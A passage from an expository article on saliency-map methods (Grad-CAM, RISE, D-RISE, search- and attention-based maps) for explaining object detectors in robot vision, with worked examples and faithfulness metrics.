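# Saliency maps for explaining object detection and manipulation in robot vision

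## What a robot's vision model outputs, and what a saliency map shows about it

A saliency map is a heatmap laid over a camera image that scores each region by how much a vision model's output depends on it. Researchers first built these maps for image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole photograph, and later adapted them to the models that robots use. In a typical case, a robot arm is about to pick a part from a tray, supervised by an operator who can stop it. The operator's screen shows the camera image with a rectangle around the part, a label such as "battery cell", and a heatmap over some of the pixels. The rectangle and label are the model's output, and the heatmap helps the operator judge whether the robot has identified the right object in the right place. Heat on the part is reassuring, but heat on a sticker beside it suggests that the model could get the answer wrong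 if somebody moves the sticker.

This use rests on two assumptions, either of which can fail while the other holds. The map has to highlight the parts of the image that the model's output depends on, and people who see the map have to judge the robot better than people who don't.

### Boxes, poses and actions

An object detector takes an image and outputs a large number of candidate boxes, most of them useless. Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues (2024), in *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models*, a study of cameras in two robot workcells, write each candidate as a vector:

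$$d = [(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2),\; O,\; (p_1, \dots, p_C)]$$

The four coordinates give two opposite corners of the bounding box. The objectness score $O$ is the probability that the box contains an object of any kind, and $p_1$ to $p_C$ are the probabilities of each of the $C$ classes the detector is trained to detect. Single-stage detectors, such as the YOLO family, compute all these values in one pass over the image. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions and then classify and refine them with a second network. They are slower and usually more accurate.

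Two filters then remove some of the candidates. A confidence threshold discards every box whose score is too low. Non-maximum suppression removes duplicates by keeping the highest-scoring box, discarding other boxes of the same class that overlap it too much, and repeating with the highest-scoring box that remains. The usual measure of overlap is IoU (intersection over union), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, which ranges from 0 to 1. The remaining boxes are the detections, each with a class label and a confidence score. This filtering matters for explanation because a small change to the image can push a candidate below the threshold or let an overlapping box outscore it, so a detection can vanish or jump even though the underlying numbers barely changed.

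To grasp an object, a robot often needs its pose as well. Govi, Sapienza and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering the Background-Induced bias in RGB based 6-DoF Object Pose Estimation*, define this as a translation $(t_x, t_y, t_z)$ and a rotation $(r_x, r_y, r_z)$ relative to the camera. These six values are continuous numbers, not class probabilities. A policy is a model that turns camera images and other inputs into robot actions, such as the next movement of each joint. A later section covers saliency maps for policies.

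Saliency methods explain one number at a time. In *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) give this as a reason why methods built for classifiers do not carry over directly to detectors, where the position of the box needs an explanation as much as the label does. The user must therefore choose a number before computing a map, such as the class probability of one candidate, the position of a box's left edge, one rotation angle, or one joint command. Different choices can give different maps for the same image and model. Below, $f(I)$ stands for the chosen number, computed on image $I$.

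### An older meaning of the word

Vision scientists used the word "saliency" before anyone applied it to neural networks, and roboticists still use it in the older sense. In *Exploring to learn visual saliency*, Craye, Lesort and colleagues (2018) quote a definition of saliency as what "makes some items in the world stand out from their neighbors". Bottom-up saliency comes from the scene alone, as with a red tool on a grey bench, while top-down saliency also depends on the task. Craye and colleagues had a mobile robot learn top-down saliency as it explored. A depth camera picked out objects standing on floors and tables, and a classifier learned to predict from the colour image where such objects were. The resulting map helps the robot find things worth examining.

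An explanatory saliency map shows which parts of an image affect a model's output, so it can differ completely from a map of what stands out to the eye. The red tool on the grey bench stands out, but it has no saliency in the explanatory sense if changing its pixels never changes the detector's score for a bolt. From here on, "saliency map" means the explanatory kind.

### Four ways to compute a map

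The oldest of the standard methods uses the gradient, the rate at which the output would change under a tiny change to each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from the case of a linear model, $f(I) = w^T I + b$, where the size of each weight in $w$ directly gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of $f$ at $I_0$. For a colour image, the map takes the largest absolute derivative over the colour channels $c$ at each pixel:

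$$M_{ij} = \max_c \left| \frac{\partial f}{\partial I_{ijc}} \right|$$

Hot pixels are those where a tiny change affects the score the most. Computing the map takes a single backward pass through the network, so it is very fast, but the map shows only how the score responds to tiny changes in the current image, and it tends to look speckled.

Grad-CAM, the most widely used gradient-based method, works inside the network instead of at the pixels. A convolutional network turns the image into a stack of feature maps, coarse grids in which each grid responds to some visual pattern. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer and give each one a weight, its gradient averaged over all $Z$ grid positions:

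$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k A^k \right)$$

The map $L$ is the weighted sum of the feature maps. ReLU sets the sum's negative values to zero because the map should show evidence for the class, and negative regions probably belong to other classes. The map can explain any differentiable output, including the score for a word in a caption. For the classifier VGG16, the grid has only 14 by 14 cells. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a square about 16 pixels wide, which a small screw may fill.

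Averaging the gradient also loses information. In *Score-CAM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested whether feature maps with higher Grad-CAM weights contribute more, by keeping only the image region each map highlighted and recording how far the class score rose. Of the three maps compared in their example, the one with the highest weight, which covered an animal's head, raised the score least.

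Perturbation-based methods avoid gradients altogether: they hide parts of the image and record what happens. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus did this in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), where they covered portions of the input and watched the classifier's output. In the usual form, called occlusion, a window slides across the image, and the heat of a region $R$ is the drop in score when the window covers it:

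$$H(R) = f(I) - f(I \text{ with } R \text{ covered})$$

The user has to choose the window size and the step. A 64-pixel window that moves 8 pixels at a time over a 224-pixel image has 441 positions, and each needs its own run of the model. Selvaraju and colleagues say Grad-CAM typically takes a tenth of the computation of such methods or less. But occlusion doesn't need access to the model's internals.

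RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) hides many places at once. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, multiply the image by a random mask $M$ that keeps some regions and blacks out others, and define the importance of a pixel $\lambda$ as the average score over all masks that keep it:

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[ f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1 \right] \approx \frac{1}{pN} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

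Here $N$ is the number of masks and $p$ the probability of keeping a region, which they set to one half. To make each mask, they draw a random grid of 7 by 7 cells, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image and shift it by a random amount. They avoid masking pixels independently partly because scattered black dots can disturb a classifier in unnatural ways. The grid allows about 560 trillion patterns, so the map is always an estimate from a sample of them. They used 4,000 masks per image for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, a deeper classifier, and each mask requires one run of the model.

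### A mug with two sufficient parts

These methods can give quite different maps of the same model, and a small example shows why. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a tiny network with two inputs, either of which is enough to produce the full output. Translate this into a mug detector. The image consists of ten patches: one holds the handle, one holds the rim, and eight hold background. Each visible part is worth 1, and the score is

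$$f = \min(1,\; \text{handle} + \text{rim})$$

When both the handle and the rim are visible, the sum is 2 and the score is 1. A tiny change to either part leaves the sum well above 1, so the gradient is zero everywhere and a gradient-based map is blank. Occluding one part at a time doesn't show that either matters, because the other part alone still gives a score of 1.

Random masks behave differently because they sometimes hide both parts. If a mask keeps the handle, the score is always 1. If it hides the handle, the score depends on the rim, which the mask keeps half the time, so the average is 0.5. The average is 0.75 whether a mask keeps or hides a background patch, because three masks out of four keep at least one of the two useful parts.

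| Patch | Gradient | Occlusion | Mean score when kept (RISE) | Mean score when hidden | Kept minus hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rim | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each background patch | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

When evidence is redundant, the methods give different results because they measure different things, not because any of them is miscalculated. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, occlusion measures the effect of removing one region while everything else stays in place, and RISE averages over cases in which much of the image is missing. A blank map over a mug therefore does not mean that the detector ignored the mug. Redundancy is common in practice, since most manufactured parts have several features that would each identify them.

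The table also shows that RISE gives every irrelevant background patch a score of 0.75. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), a mathematical comparison of 26 explanation methods, traces this to RISE's definition, which averages the model's score over masks that include a feature and ignores masks that leave it out. The last column subtracts the average over the masks that leave the feature out, which gives zero for the background. If every combination of patches is equally likely, this difference is the Banzhaf value, a quantity from cooperative game theory that measures how much a player adds to a coalition on average. In the same framework, occlusion considers only the coalition of all the other features, so it neglects interactions between features.

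Sampling makes the values of the background patches scatter around 0.75. Without this scatter, the offset would be harmless, because software usually stretches a map's values over the whole colour scale, so the background would appear in the coldest colour. In the mug example, using 4,000 masks leaves a standard error of about 0.015 on each background patch. That is much smaller than the 0.25 gap between mug and background, but a feature that shifted the score by only 0.01 would be indistinguishable from the noise. Petsiuk and colleagues show failures of this kind, in which a RISE map highlights the important features but also contains speckle around them.

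### True to the model or convincing to a person

The mug's map looks sensible, with heat on the handle and the rim. How sensible a map looks to a person is called its plausibility, while faithfulness is how well the map reflects what the model's output depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) discuss this distinction for language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and it applies unchanged to images. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Human ratings of a map therefore measure plausibility. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detectors, also credits RISE with plausibility when it lists as an advantage that the method's smooth maps agree better with human explanations.

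In Jacovi and Goldberg's view, a plausible but unfaithful map may be the worst case because the user will believe it. They also argue that better performance by users is no evidence of faithfulness. In their invented example, a system highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to reject answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Similarly, if a robot's heatmaps happened to look tidy on correct detections and messy on wrong ones, they could help an operator spot errors without showing anything true about how the detector works.

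Probably no heatmap can be strictly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg note that tests of heatmaps usually assume that the parts of the input contribute independently. The mug breaks that assumption because the handle's contribution depends on whether the rim is visible. They recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. That standard seems right for robots too, since the range of objects and backgrounds they see is often narrow enough to check.

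### Measuring faithfulness by removing and restoring pixels

The usual tests of faithfulness change the image and record the model's score after each change. The deletion test of Petsiuk and colleagues removes the hottest pixels first. If the map is faithful, the score should drop sharply early on, so a small area under the curve is good. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the hottest pixels first, so a large area is good. On ImageNet photographs with ResNet50, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 and 0.662 for a sliding window. RISE did best on both tests, though the deletion test somewhat favors it, because RISE builds its maps by dimming pixels to black and the test sets pixels to a constant value.

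The two tests can also disagree about the same map, because a map can do well on insertion by ranking one sufficient region first, but to do well on deletion it must rank all the redundant evidence high. Suppose one map of the mug ranks the handle first, the rim second and the background last, while another ranks the handle first, the background second and the rim last. Both maps get an area of 0.95 in the insertion test, because the handle alone restores the full score. In the deletion test, where lower is better, the first map gets 0.15 and the second gets 0.95, because the score does not fall until the rim is removed.

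A more general weakness is that a half-erased image is unlike anything in the model's training data, so the score may change for reasons unrelated to the lost evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval region pasted onto a plain canvas, which a classifier may label a balloon. They therefore blur the starting image for insertion, but use a constant fill for deletion because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings. The choice of fill greatly affects the scores. Petsiuk and colleagues report an insertion score of 0.615 for Grad-CAM on VGG16, while Wang and colleagues, who set pixels to fixed values, report 0.357 for the same method, classifier and dataset. The two experiments differ in other details, but Petsiuk and colleagues found that blurring raised the scores of all methods. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case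 study on breast MRI scans, adds that results also depend on the size of the patches and on whether the test tracks the model's confidence in its predicted class or in the correct class. When a robot has misidentified a part, these classes differ, so the test produces a different curve for each. Deletion and insertion scores are therefore comparable only within a single experiment that makes the same choices throughout.

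### Measuring whether the heat lies on the object

Other measures compare the map with a box or outline that a person drew around the object. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the simplest of these, the pointing game, which scores the share of maps whose highest-valued point lies on the object. The paper also gives the score for always pointing at the centre of the image, a baseline that should accompany every pointing-game result. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of photographs, the centre scores 69.5% because photographers put their subjects in the middle. The plain gradient, with VGG16, scored 76.0%, only 6.5 percentage points more. On COCO, a dataset with more crowded scenes, the centre scored 27.7% and the gradient 37.1%. The centre would again be a strong baseline for a robot's wrist camera that points straight at the part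 it is about to grasp.

Since the pointing game uses one pixel, it is blind to the rest of the map. The energy-based pointing game, which Wang and colleagues proposed, uses all of it. Its score is the share of the map's total heat that falls inside the box, and *SS-CAM* (2020) gives the formula as

$$\text{Proportion} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j) \in \text{box}} L_{ij}}{\sum_{(i,j) \in \text{box}} L_{ij} + \sum_{(i,j) \notin \text{box}} L_{ij}}$$

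The offset in the mug example lowers a map's score on this measure. If the box covers the handle and the rim, two of the ten patches, the raw RISE map has 2 units of heat inside the box and 8 × 0.75 = 6 outside, so its share is 25%. A uniform map, which contains no information, would get 20%. The pointing game still counts the raw map as a success because its hottest point is on the mug. Subtracting the averages for hidden patches raises the share to 100%, with the same masks and the same model.

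Something similar probably explains published results. Wang and colleagues found that RISE put the smallest share of its heat inside the correct box of eight methods, 36.3%, against 63.7% for their own Score-CAM. For object detectors, *G-CAME* (2023) reports that D-RISE, an extension of RISE to detectors, put only 18.4% of its heat inside the correct box, although its hottest point fell inside 86% of the time. For G-CAME, a gradient-based method, the figures were over 65% and 98%. A map as diffuse as D-RISE's looks worse on a screen, but the low share alone does not show that D-RISE ranks the regions wrongly.

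Both pointing games share a deeper limitation, because the box they use records where the object is, not what the model used. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that a map can lie on the object and still be unfaithful if the model relied on the surroundings, and that a faithful map can score badly for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues show a map for "sink" that highlights the faucet. They count it as a typical failure of the network's attention, caused by faucets and sinks appearing together in photographs. The map does fail to locate the sink, but if the classifier uses the faucet as evidence, the map is correct, and an operator would want to see it. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues found the same pattern in object detectors, where a faucet outside the box helped the detector locate the sink.

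High scores on any of these measures mean little without a comparison. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), which tests heatmaps for a model that spots AI-edited pictures, sets a condition that would also suit robot vision. A map counts as an explanation only if deleting the areas it highlights changes the model's score more than deleting those highlighted by the best trivial control, and the confidence interval for the difference must exclude zero. The three controls, none of which uses the model, are a random map, one that always marks the centre and one that marks edges.

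## Covering parts of the image to explain one detection: D-RISE

D-RISE (detector randomized input sampling for explanation) computes a separate saliency map for each detection. For example, if a robot is about to grasp the leftmost of three identical cups, a classifier-style heatmap for "cup" may cover all three and so fail to show an operator why the detector put a box around the left one. Petsiuk and colleagues released D-RISE in 2020 as an extension of RISE and presented it at CVPR in 2021. The detectors they explained are now old, but later papers still use D-RISE as a baseline.

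### Why a classifier's map does not fit a detector

In the case of Grad-CAM and the detector YOLOv3, the problem follows from the formula. The last layer of YOLOv3 outputs a grid in which each position holds complete detection vectors of 85 numbers: four coordinates, an objectness score and 80 class probabilities. The "cup" score of one detection is therefore a single cell of a single feature map $A^k$. Its gradient is 1 at that cell and 0 everywhere else, so Grad-CAM gives a weight to that feature map only:

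$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}, \qquad L = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(A^k)$$

But $A^k$ holds the cup scores for every position in the image, so the map highlights all the cups, not just the one the user asked about. Petsiuk and colleagues show the same problem with people in a crowded photograph, and in their examples the plain gradient could not single out one detection either.

The position of the box also needs an explanation, but a detector has no fixed output for "a cup in exactly this rectangle" the way a classifier has one for "cup". When a mask hides part of the image, the candidate boxes shift, shrink or vanish. A perturbation-based method therefore needs a rule for choosing which candidate on the masked image to compare with the original detection, and a way to turn the comparison into one number.

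### The algorithm

D-RISE makes both decisions with a similarity score. The procedure is:

1. Choose a target detection $d_t$, with box $L_t$ and class probabilities $P_t$.
2. Make $N$ random masks $M_i$ as in RISE. Petsiuk and colleagues mostly used 5,000 masks drawn on a 16 by 16 grid, with each cell visible half the time.
3. Run the detector on each masked image and collect its candidates $d_j$.
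4. Score every candidate by its similarity to the target:

$$s(d_t, d_j) = \mathrm{IoU}(L_t, L_j) \cdot \frac{P_t \cdot P_j}{\lVert P_t \rVert\, \lVert P_j \rVert} \cdot O_j$$

5. Keep the best score for each mask, $w_i = \max_j s(d_t, d_j)$.
6. Add up the masks with these scores as weights, $H = \sum_i w_i M_i$.

The fraction in step 4 is the cosine similarity of the two lists of class probabilities, which is 1 when they have the same proportions. $O_j$ is the candidate's objectness.

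For example, the target might be the left cup, which the detector recognizes by its handle. With one mask that leaves the handle visible, the best candidate has an IoU of 0.9 with the target box, a cosine similarity of 0.95 and an objectness of 0.8, so the mask's weight is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.684. With another mask that hides the handle, the best candidate's values give a weight of only 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.09. Each pixel's score is the sum of the weights of the masks that leave it visible, so a pixel visible under both masks gets 0.684 + 0.09 = 0.774. Over thousands of masks, the handle's pixels get mostly high weights, while a background pixel gets a mix of high and low ones.

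Because the score is a product, one low factor makes the whole score low. The middle cup may have a cosine similarity of 0.99 and an objectness of 0.95, but if its box has an IoU of only 0.05 with the target box, it scores 0.047. The IoU factor thus lets D-RISE distinguish between identical objects. The cosine similarity stays at 1 if all the class probabilities fall by half, but in YOLOv3 the objectness factor can reflect this loss of confidence. D-RISE omits that factor for Faster R-CNN, which doesn't output an objectness score.

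The target doesn't have to come from the detector. A user can draw a box around an object the detector missed, give it a label, set its objectness to 1 and compute a map for it. A gradient-based method has no output to start from in that case. D-RISE also needs no access to the network's internals, and the same set of masked images can be used to explain every detection in the picture. However, it has to run the detector thousands of times per image, which took about 70 seconds for YOLOv3 on the data-centre GPU used in the paper.

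### Scores on YOLOv3

Petsiuk and colleagues compared D-RISE with the plain gradient and Grad-CAM on every detection YOLOv3 made in the COCO 2017 validation images. They scored the pointing game twice, once with the object's box and once with its exact outline.

| Method | Hottest point in box | Hottest point in outline | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
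| Gradient | 73.0% | 52.0% | 0.0464 | 0.456 |
| Grad-CAM | 52.3% | 42.1% | 0.0762 | 0.405 |
| D-RISE | 96.6% | 84.6% | 0.0440 | 0.562 |

A conference poster by Petsiuk and colleagues swaps the box and outline headings. An outline lies inside its box, so the higher score must be for boxes.

D-RISE leads by a wide margin on the pointing game, but on deletion it barely beats the plain gradient. It also has an advantage on the deletion and insertion tests, because they track the same similarity score that D-RISE uses to weight its masks, whereas the two baselines explained only a class probability. Some of the gap probably comes from this choice of score rather than from the difference between masks and gradients. Later results also suggest this. *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2024) compared D-RISE with ODAM, a gradient-based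 method that computes one map per detection. With YOLOv3, ODAM put its hottest point on the object in 98.4% of cases, against 88.2% for D-RISE. D-RISE kept a narrow lead on insertion, 0.752 to 0.733.

### A detector with a planted flaw

Faithfulness is usually hard to test because nobody knows what the model relies on. Petsiuk and colleagues addressed this by adding known cues to the training data. They put a blue dot on the top-left corner of the box around every fire hydrant in COCO and a yellow dot on the top-right corner of the box around every stop sign, then trained YOLOv3 on these images for 50 epochs. On clean test images, its average precision, a standard score that penalises both misses and false alarms, was about 11% lower for hydrants and 13% lower for stop signs in relative terms, but did not fall for the other classes. The detector had evidently learned to use the dots, though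 not to depend on them completely.

They then moved the dots. A blue dot far from any hydrant could make the detector draw a false "fire hydrant" box on empty background, and the D-RISE map for that box highlighted the dot. Moving the dot from the corner of a hydrant's box to the inside made the predicted box narrower. In a street scene with a yellow dot, the biased detector correctly found a red stop sign but also reported the blue sign below it as a stop sign. Only the map for the false detection highlighted the dot, so D-RISE distinguished the evidence for two detections of the same class in one image.

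This is the best evidence in the paper that the maps are faithful, because the cause was known in advance. But it consists of selected images, with no count of how often the map highlighted the dot. A dot is also an easy case because one or two grid cells can hide it completely. A detector's reliance on the texture of a whole tabletop would be harder to identify, since a mask that leaves half the cells visible nearly always leaves plenty of texture.

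### What the maps showed about context and mistakes

On ordinary COCO images, D-RISE maps often highlighted areas outside the bounding box or a small part of the object. Ski poles helped the detector find skis, the Apple logo helped it find a laptop, and cats' faces mattered more than their bodies. This is not necessarily a fault, but a robot whose detector relies on a logo to find laptops may miss those of other brands.

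To find patterns in what the detector relied on, Petsiuk and colleagues averaged the maps by class. They cropped each map to the detection and some of its surroundings, scaled the crops to a common size and took the mean. For people, the heat concentrated on the upper body, while for giraffes it spread over the whole animal. Heat above sinks showed that the detector used faucets, which the researchers had not thought of beforehand. In the biased detector, the average map for each of the two marked classes had a hot spot at the corner where the dots had been, which someone could have noticed without knowing about the dots. Such averages take a lot of computation. For YOLOv3, Petsiuk and colleagues used about 40,000 images with 5,000 masks each, or some 200 million runs of the detector.

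They also used the maps to examine errors of three kinds:

- **Missed objects.** YOLOv3 overlooked a backpack, but the map for the box it should have drawn was hot on the straps. Petsiuk and colleagues infer that the network had picked up the relevant features and that the failure came later, perhaps when non-maximum suppression removed the box. A map with no hot region would suggest instead that the network had never learned the features.
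- **Misplaced boxes.** A box around an umbrella extended too far. Subtracting the map for the correct box from the map for the predicted one left heat on the handle, which had stretched the box.
- **Wrong labels.** The detector labelled a television as a microwave. Here they compared the map for the predicted label with the map for the correct one.

A heatmap shows where the evidence for a detection is, but the reader has to infer why the detector responded to it. Petsiuk and colleagues give two different explanations for the error with the television. In the text of the paper they attribute it to the television's surroundings, but in the caption they say that the model confused its panel with that of a microwave. They also explain in two ways why the biased detector labelled a hydrant "bottle". In the text they attribute the label to the hydrant's top, which resembles a bottle top, and in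 the caption to the blue dot. The two explanations for the television would call for different repairs, since clearing the shelf around it would help only if the surroundings caused the error.

### The user study

Petsiuk and colleagues also tested whether people could tell a better detector from a worse one by its maps. They compared YOLOv3 with its smaller version, YOLOv3-Tiny, whose mean average precision on COCO was 55.3% and 33.1% respectively, using 242 objects that both had detected correctly. Workers on the online platform Mechanical Turk saw each object with one D-RISE map from each detector. The detectors were labeled "Robot 1" and "Robot 2" in random order, and the workers rated which explanation was more reasonable on a five-point scale. Thirty-two workers gave a total of 1,210 ratings, five per object. They preferred YOLOv3's map in 50.2% of the ratings and YOLOv3-Tiny's in 27.4%,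 and had no preference in 22.4%.

Among ratings that expressed a preference, about 65% favoured the stronger detector, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This suggests that more accurate detectors tend to have more sensible-looking maps. The workers rated only how plausible the maps looked. The study can't show whether the maps improved anyone's judgement of a detection, because every detection was correct, leaving no errors to catch, and no group worked without maps. A test of judgement would have to mix correct and incorrect detections, show the maps to only some of the participants and count how many errors each group caught.

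### Searching for the best regions

Newer detectors than YOLOv3 include open-vocabulary ones, which look for whatever a written description names and so suit robots that take spoken or typed orders. Grounding DINO does this by fusing text features with image features. Florence-2, a multimodal language model, writes out labels and box coordinates as text, without confidence scores. D-RISE runs on both because it needs only inputs and outputs, but gradient-based methods do poorly on Grounding DINO. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the hottest point of the saliency map lay on the object in only 17% of COCO cases for Grad-CAM and 54% for ODAM. They attribute this to the fusion, which makes the gradient reflect the text as well as the image.

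Their own method, Visual Precision Search, replaces random masks with a search. It divides the image into about 100 patches that follow the edges of things, and gives each set of patches $S$ a score made of two parts:

$$F(S) = g(S) + \bigl(1 - g(V \setminus S)\bigr)$$

Here $V$ is the set of all patches, and $g$ is the highest product of IoU and class confidence among the candidates when only the given patches are visible. The first part rewards patches that are enough for the detection by themselves, and the second rewards patches whose removal destroys it. The search starts with no patches and repeatedly adds the one that raises $F$ the most, until all are ranked.

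The mug detector whose score is 1 whenever the handle or the rim is visible shows why both parts of $F$ are useful. If the search picks the handle first, $F$ is 1. Adding the rim then raises $F$ to 2, because the detector no longer finds a mug in the remaining patches, while adding background leaves it at 1. With the first part alone, adding either would give the same value. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern on Grounding DINO, where using only the first part barely changed the insertion score (from 0.546 to 0.537) but more than doubled the deletion score (from 0.0375 to 0.0799).

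The method can still fail when evidence is more redundant. If the mug also has a printed logo that is sufficient by itself, then once the handle is chosen, adding the rim, the logo or a piece of background leaves $F$ at 1, so $F$ gives no basis for choosing the rim over the table. Random masks would still rank all three parts above the background. Real detectors rarely produce exact ties, but the example casts doubt on a mathematical guarantee from Chen and colleagues. They argued that a step-by-step search comes provably close to the best set because $F$ has diminishing returns, meaning that a patch adds less the more patches are already there. Here the handle, rim and logo add 1, 0 and 1 in that order, so the logo adds more after the rim is included than it would have before.

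*PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the guarantee fails in general. By the formula, $F(S) + F(V \setminus S) = 2$ for every set $S$, so as $S$ grows, any gain in $F(S)$ is matched by an equal loss in $F(V \setminus S)$. If $F$ had diminishing returns, it would therefore also have increasing returns, and both can hold only if each patch always adds the same amount. The search may still work well in practice, but experiments have to show that.

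On Grounding DINO, the experiments mostly favour the search. An earlier paper, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation*, introduced a faster variant that discards unpromising patches early and compares only the best remaining ones in detail. Its results for correctly detected COCO objects include the cost of each method:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Detector runs |
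|---|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | 0.441 | 0.0402 | 5,000 |
| Visual Precision Search, 100 patches | 0.546 | 0.0375 | 10,100 |
| Visual Precision Search, 50 patches | 0.520 | 0.0375 | 2,549 |
| PhaseWin, 100 patches | 0.514 | 0.0410 | 2,853 |
| PhaseWin, 50 patches | 0.479 | 0.0424 | 537 |

Almost all the gains are in insertion. On deletion, Visual Precision Search is only slightly better than D-RISE, and PhaseWin is slightly worse. The insertion gains are less surprising because the test tracks $g(S)$, one of the two parts of the score $F$ that the search maximises at each step. With Florence-2, the larger gain was in deletion, which halved from 0.097 to 0.048, while insertion rose only from 0.748 to 0.776.

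Counting detector runs for a single object also overstates the searches' advantage. D-RISE uses the same 5,000 runs to explain every object in the image, but a search has to start again for each one. For a tray of ten parts, PhaseWin with 50 patches would need about 5,400 runs, slightly more than D-RISE.

Visual Precision Search outperforms D-RISE more clearly when explaining the detector's failures. Chen and colleagues took objects that Grounding DINO had mislabelled and checked whether showing it only the top-ranked patches led to a correct detection. It did in 69.7% of the COCO cases with Visual Precision Search, compared with 50.3% with D-RISE. For objects the detector had missed, the figures were 41.3% and 26.9%. In many of these cases, the background had interfered, and hiding it corrected the detection. This could help an engineer diagnose a robot's errors afterwards, but not an operator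 while the robot is running, because the search needs the correct box and label as its target.

It also needs the detector's weak candidates. When Chen and colleagues removed candidates with a confidence below 0.35, the insertion score fell from 0.546 to 0.486 and the deletion score worsened from 0.0375 to 0.0641. Robot software that passes on only the final detections would therefore get poorer maps. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2024) handles joint evidence differently. It uses Shapley values, another measure from cooperative game theory, together with a measure of how much groups of pixels contribute jointly.

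### Reading the map from the detector's attention

Detections from detection transformers, or DETR-type detectors, can be explained with much less computation. These detectors have a fixed set of "object queries", each of which can become one detection. In every decoder layer, cross-attention weights determine how much information a query takes from each position in the image. *EIVE* (Xiang, Li and Dai, 2026) turns these weights into a heatmap. It finds the query that best matches the target in class and box, then combines that query's weights across the six decoder layers so that positions with high attention in most layers stand out.

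The detector has already computed the attention weights, so an attention map takes only 0.04 to 0.08 seconds per object on COCO. In the same tests, D-RISE took 18 to 56 seconds with 2,000 masks, and Visual Precision Search took 63 to 118 seconds. Only the attention maps are fast enough to use while a robot is moving. On Deformable DETR, one of five detectors in the study, they also had the best insertion score for the class, 0.387 compared with 0.270 for D-RISE and 0.310 for Visual Precision Search. The three deletion scores were nearly equal, at 0.321, 0.320 and 0.314.

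Attention weights record where a query took information from, which is not quite the same as what changed its output. The encoder mixes information between positions before the decoder starts, so a cell with high attention over a cup may carry evidence from the table. The attention maps' pointing-game score of 99.6% on Deformable DETR is therefore weak evidence that they explain its detections. This detector samples only a few points around each query's reference point, so its attention probably lies near the object by design. Xiang and colleagues train detectors to keep their attention near the correct box. This slightly improved detection and also improved insertion scores, but it means that high attention inside the box partly reflects what the training rewarded.

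In one example, DETR labelled a cup as a bowl when its attention missed the handle and fell on the overall shape. In another, it labelled a person as a bed when its attention spread to the quilt and pillow. A robot's operator could recognise either pattern, but a few examples do not show how often these patterns accompany errors.

The study's results also cast doubt on any fixed ranking of the methods. On the five DETR-type detectors, the hottest point of Visual Precision Search lay on the object in 28% to 40% of COCO cases, compared with 59% to 74% for D-RISE. On Grounding DINO, Visual Precision Search had beaten D-RISE by 99% to 95%. Xiang and colleagues' use of 50 patches instead of 100 cannot fully explain the difference, because Gu and colleagues measured 98% on Grounding DINO with 50. The detectors or details of the set-up must also contribute, so anyone choosing a method for a robot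 would have to repeat the tests on that robot's detector.

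## Separate maps for the label and the box edges, and the random-weights test

Because D-RISE uses a single similarity score, its map mixes the evidence for what an object is with the evidence for where its edges are. Grasping depends on both being right. Suppose a part is 60 mm wide and the detector labels it correctly, but a shadow leads it to draw the right edge of the box 20 mm too far out. The box still has an IoU of 0.75 with the correct one, well above the 0.5 that many benchmarks require. But its centre is off by 10 mm, and a gripper that opens to 76 mm, leaving 8 mm of clearance on each side, would bring one finger down on the part. The map for the label may look perfect, so an engineer looking for the cause needs a separate map for the right edge.

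### Five maps for each detection

*DExT* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2022) presents an open-source toolkit that computes a gradient-based map for each of a detection's five outputs: the label and the box coordinates $x_{\min}$, $y_{\min}$, $x_{\max}$ and $y_{\max}$. For the label, it uses the logit, which is the class score before the network converts its scores into probabilities. For the edges, it first converts the detector's raw box offsets into image coordinates, so that each gradient refers to an edge's position in the image.

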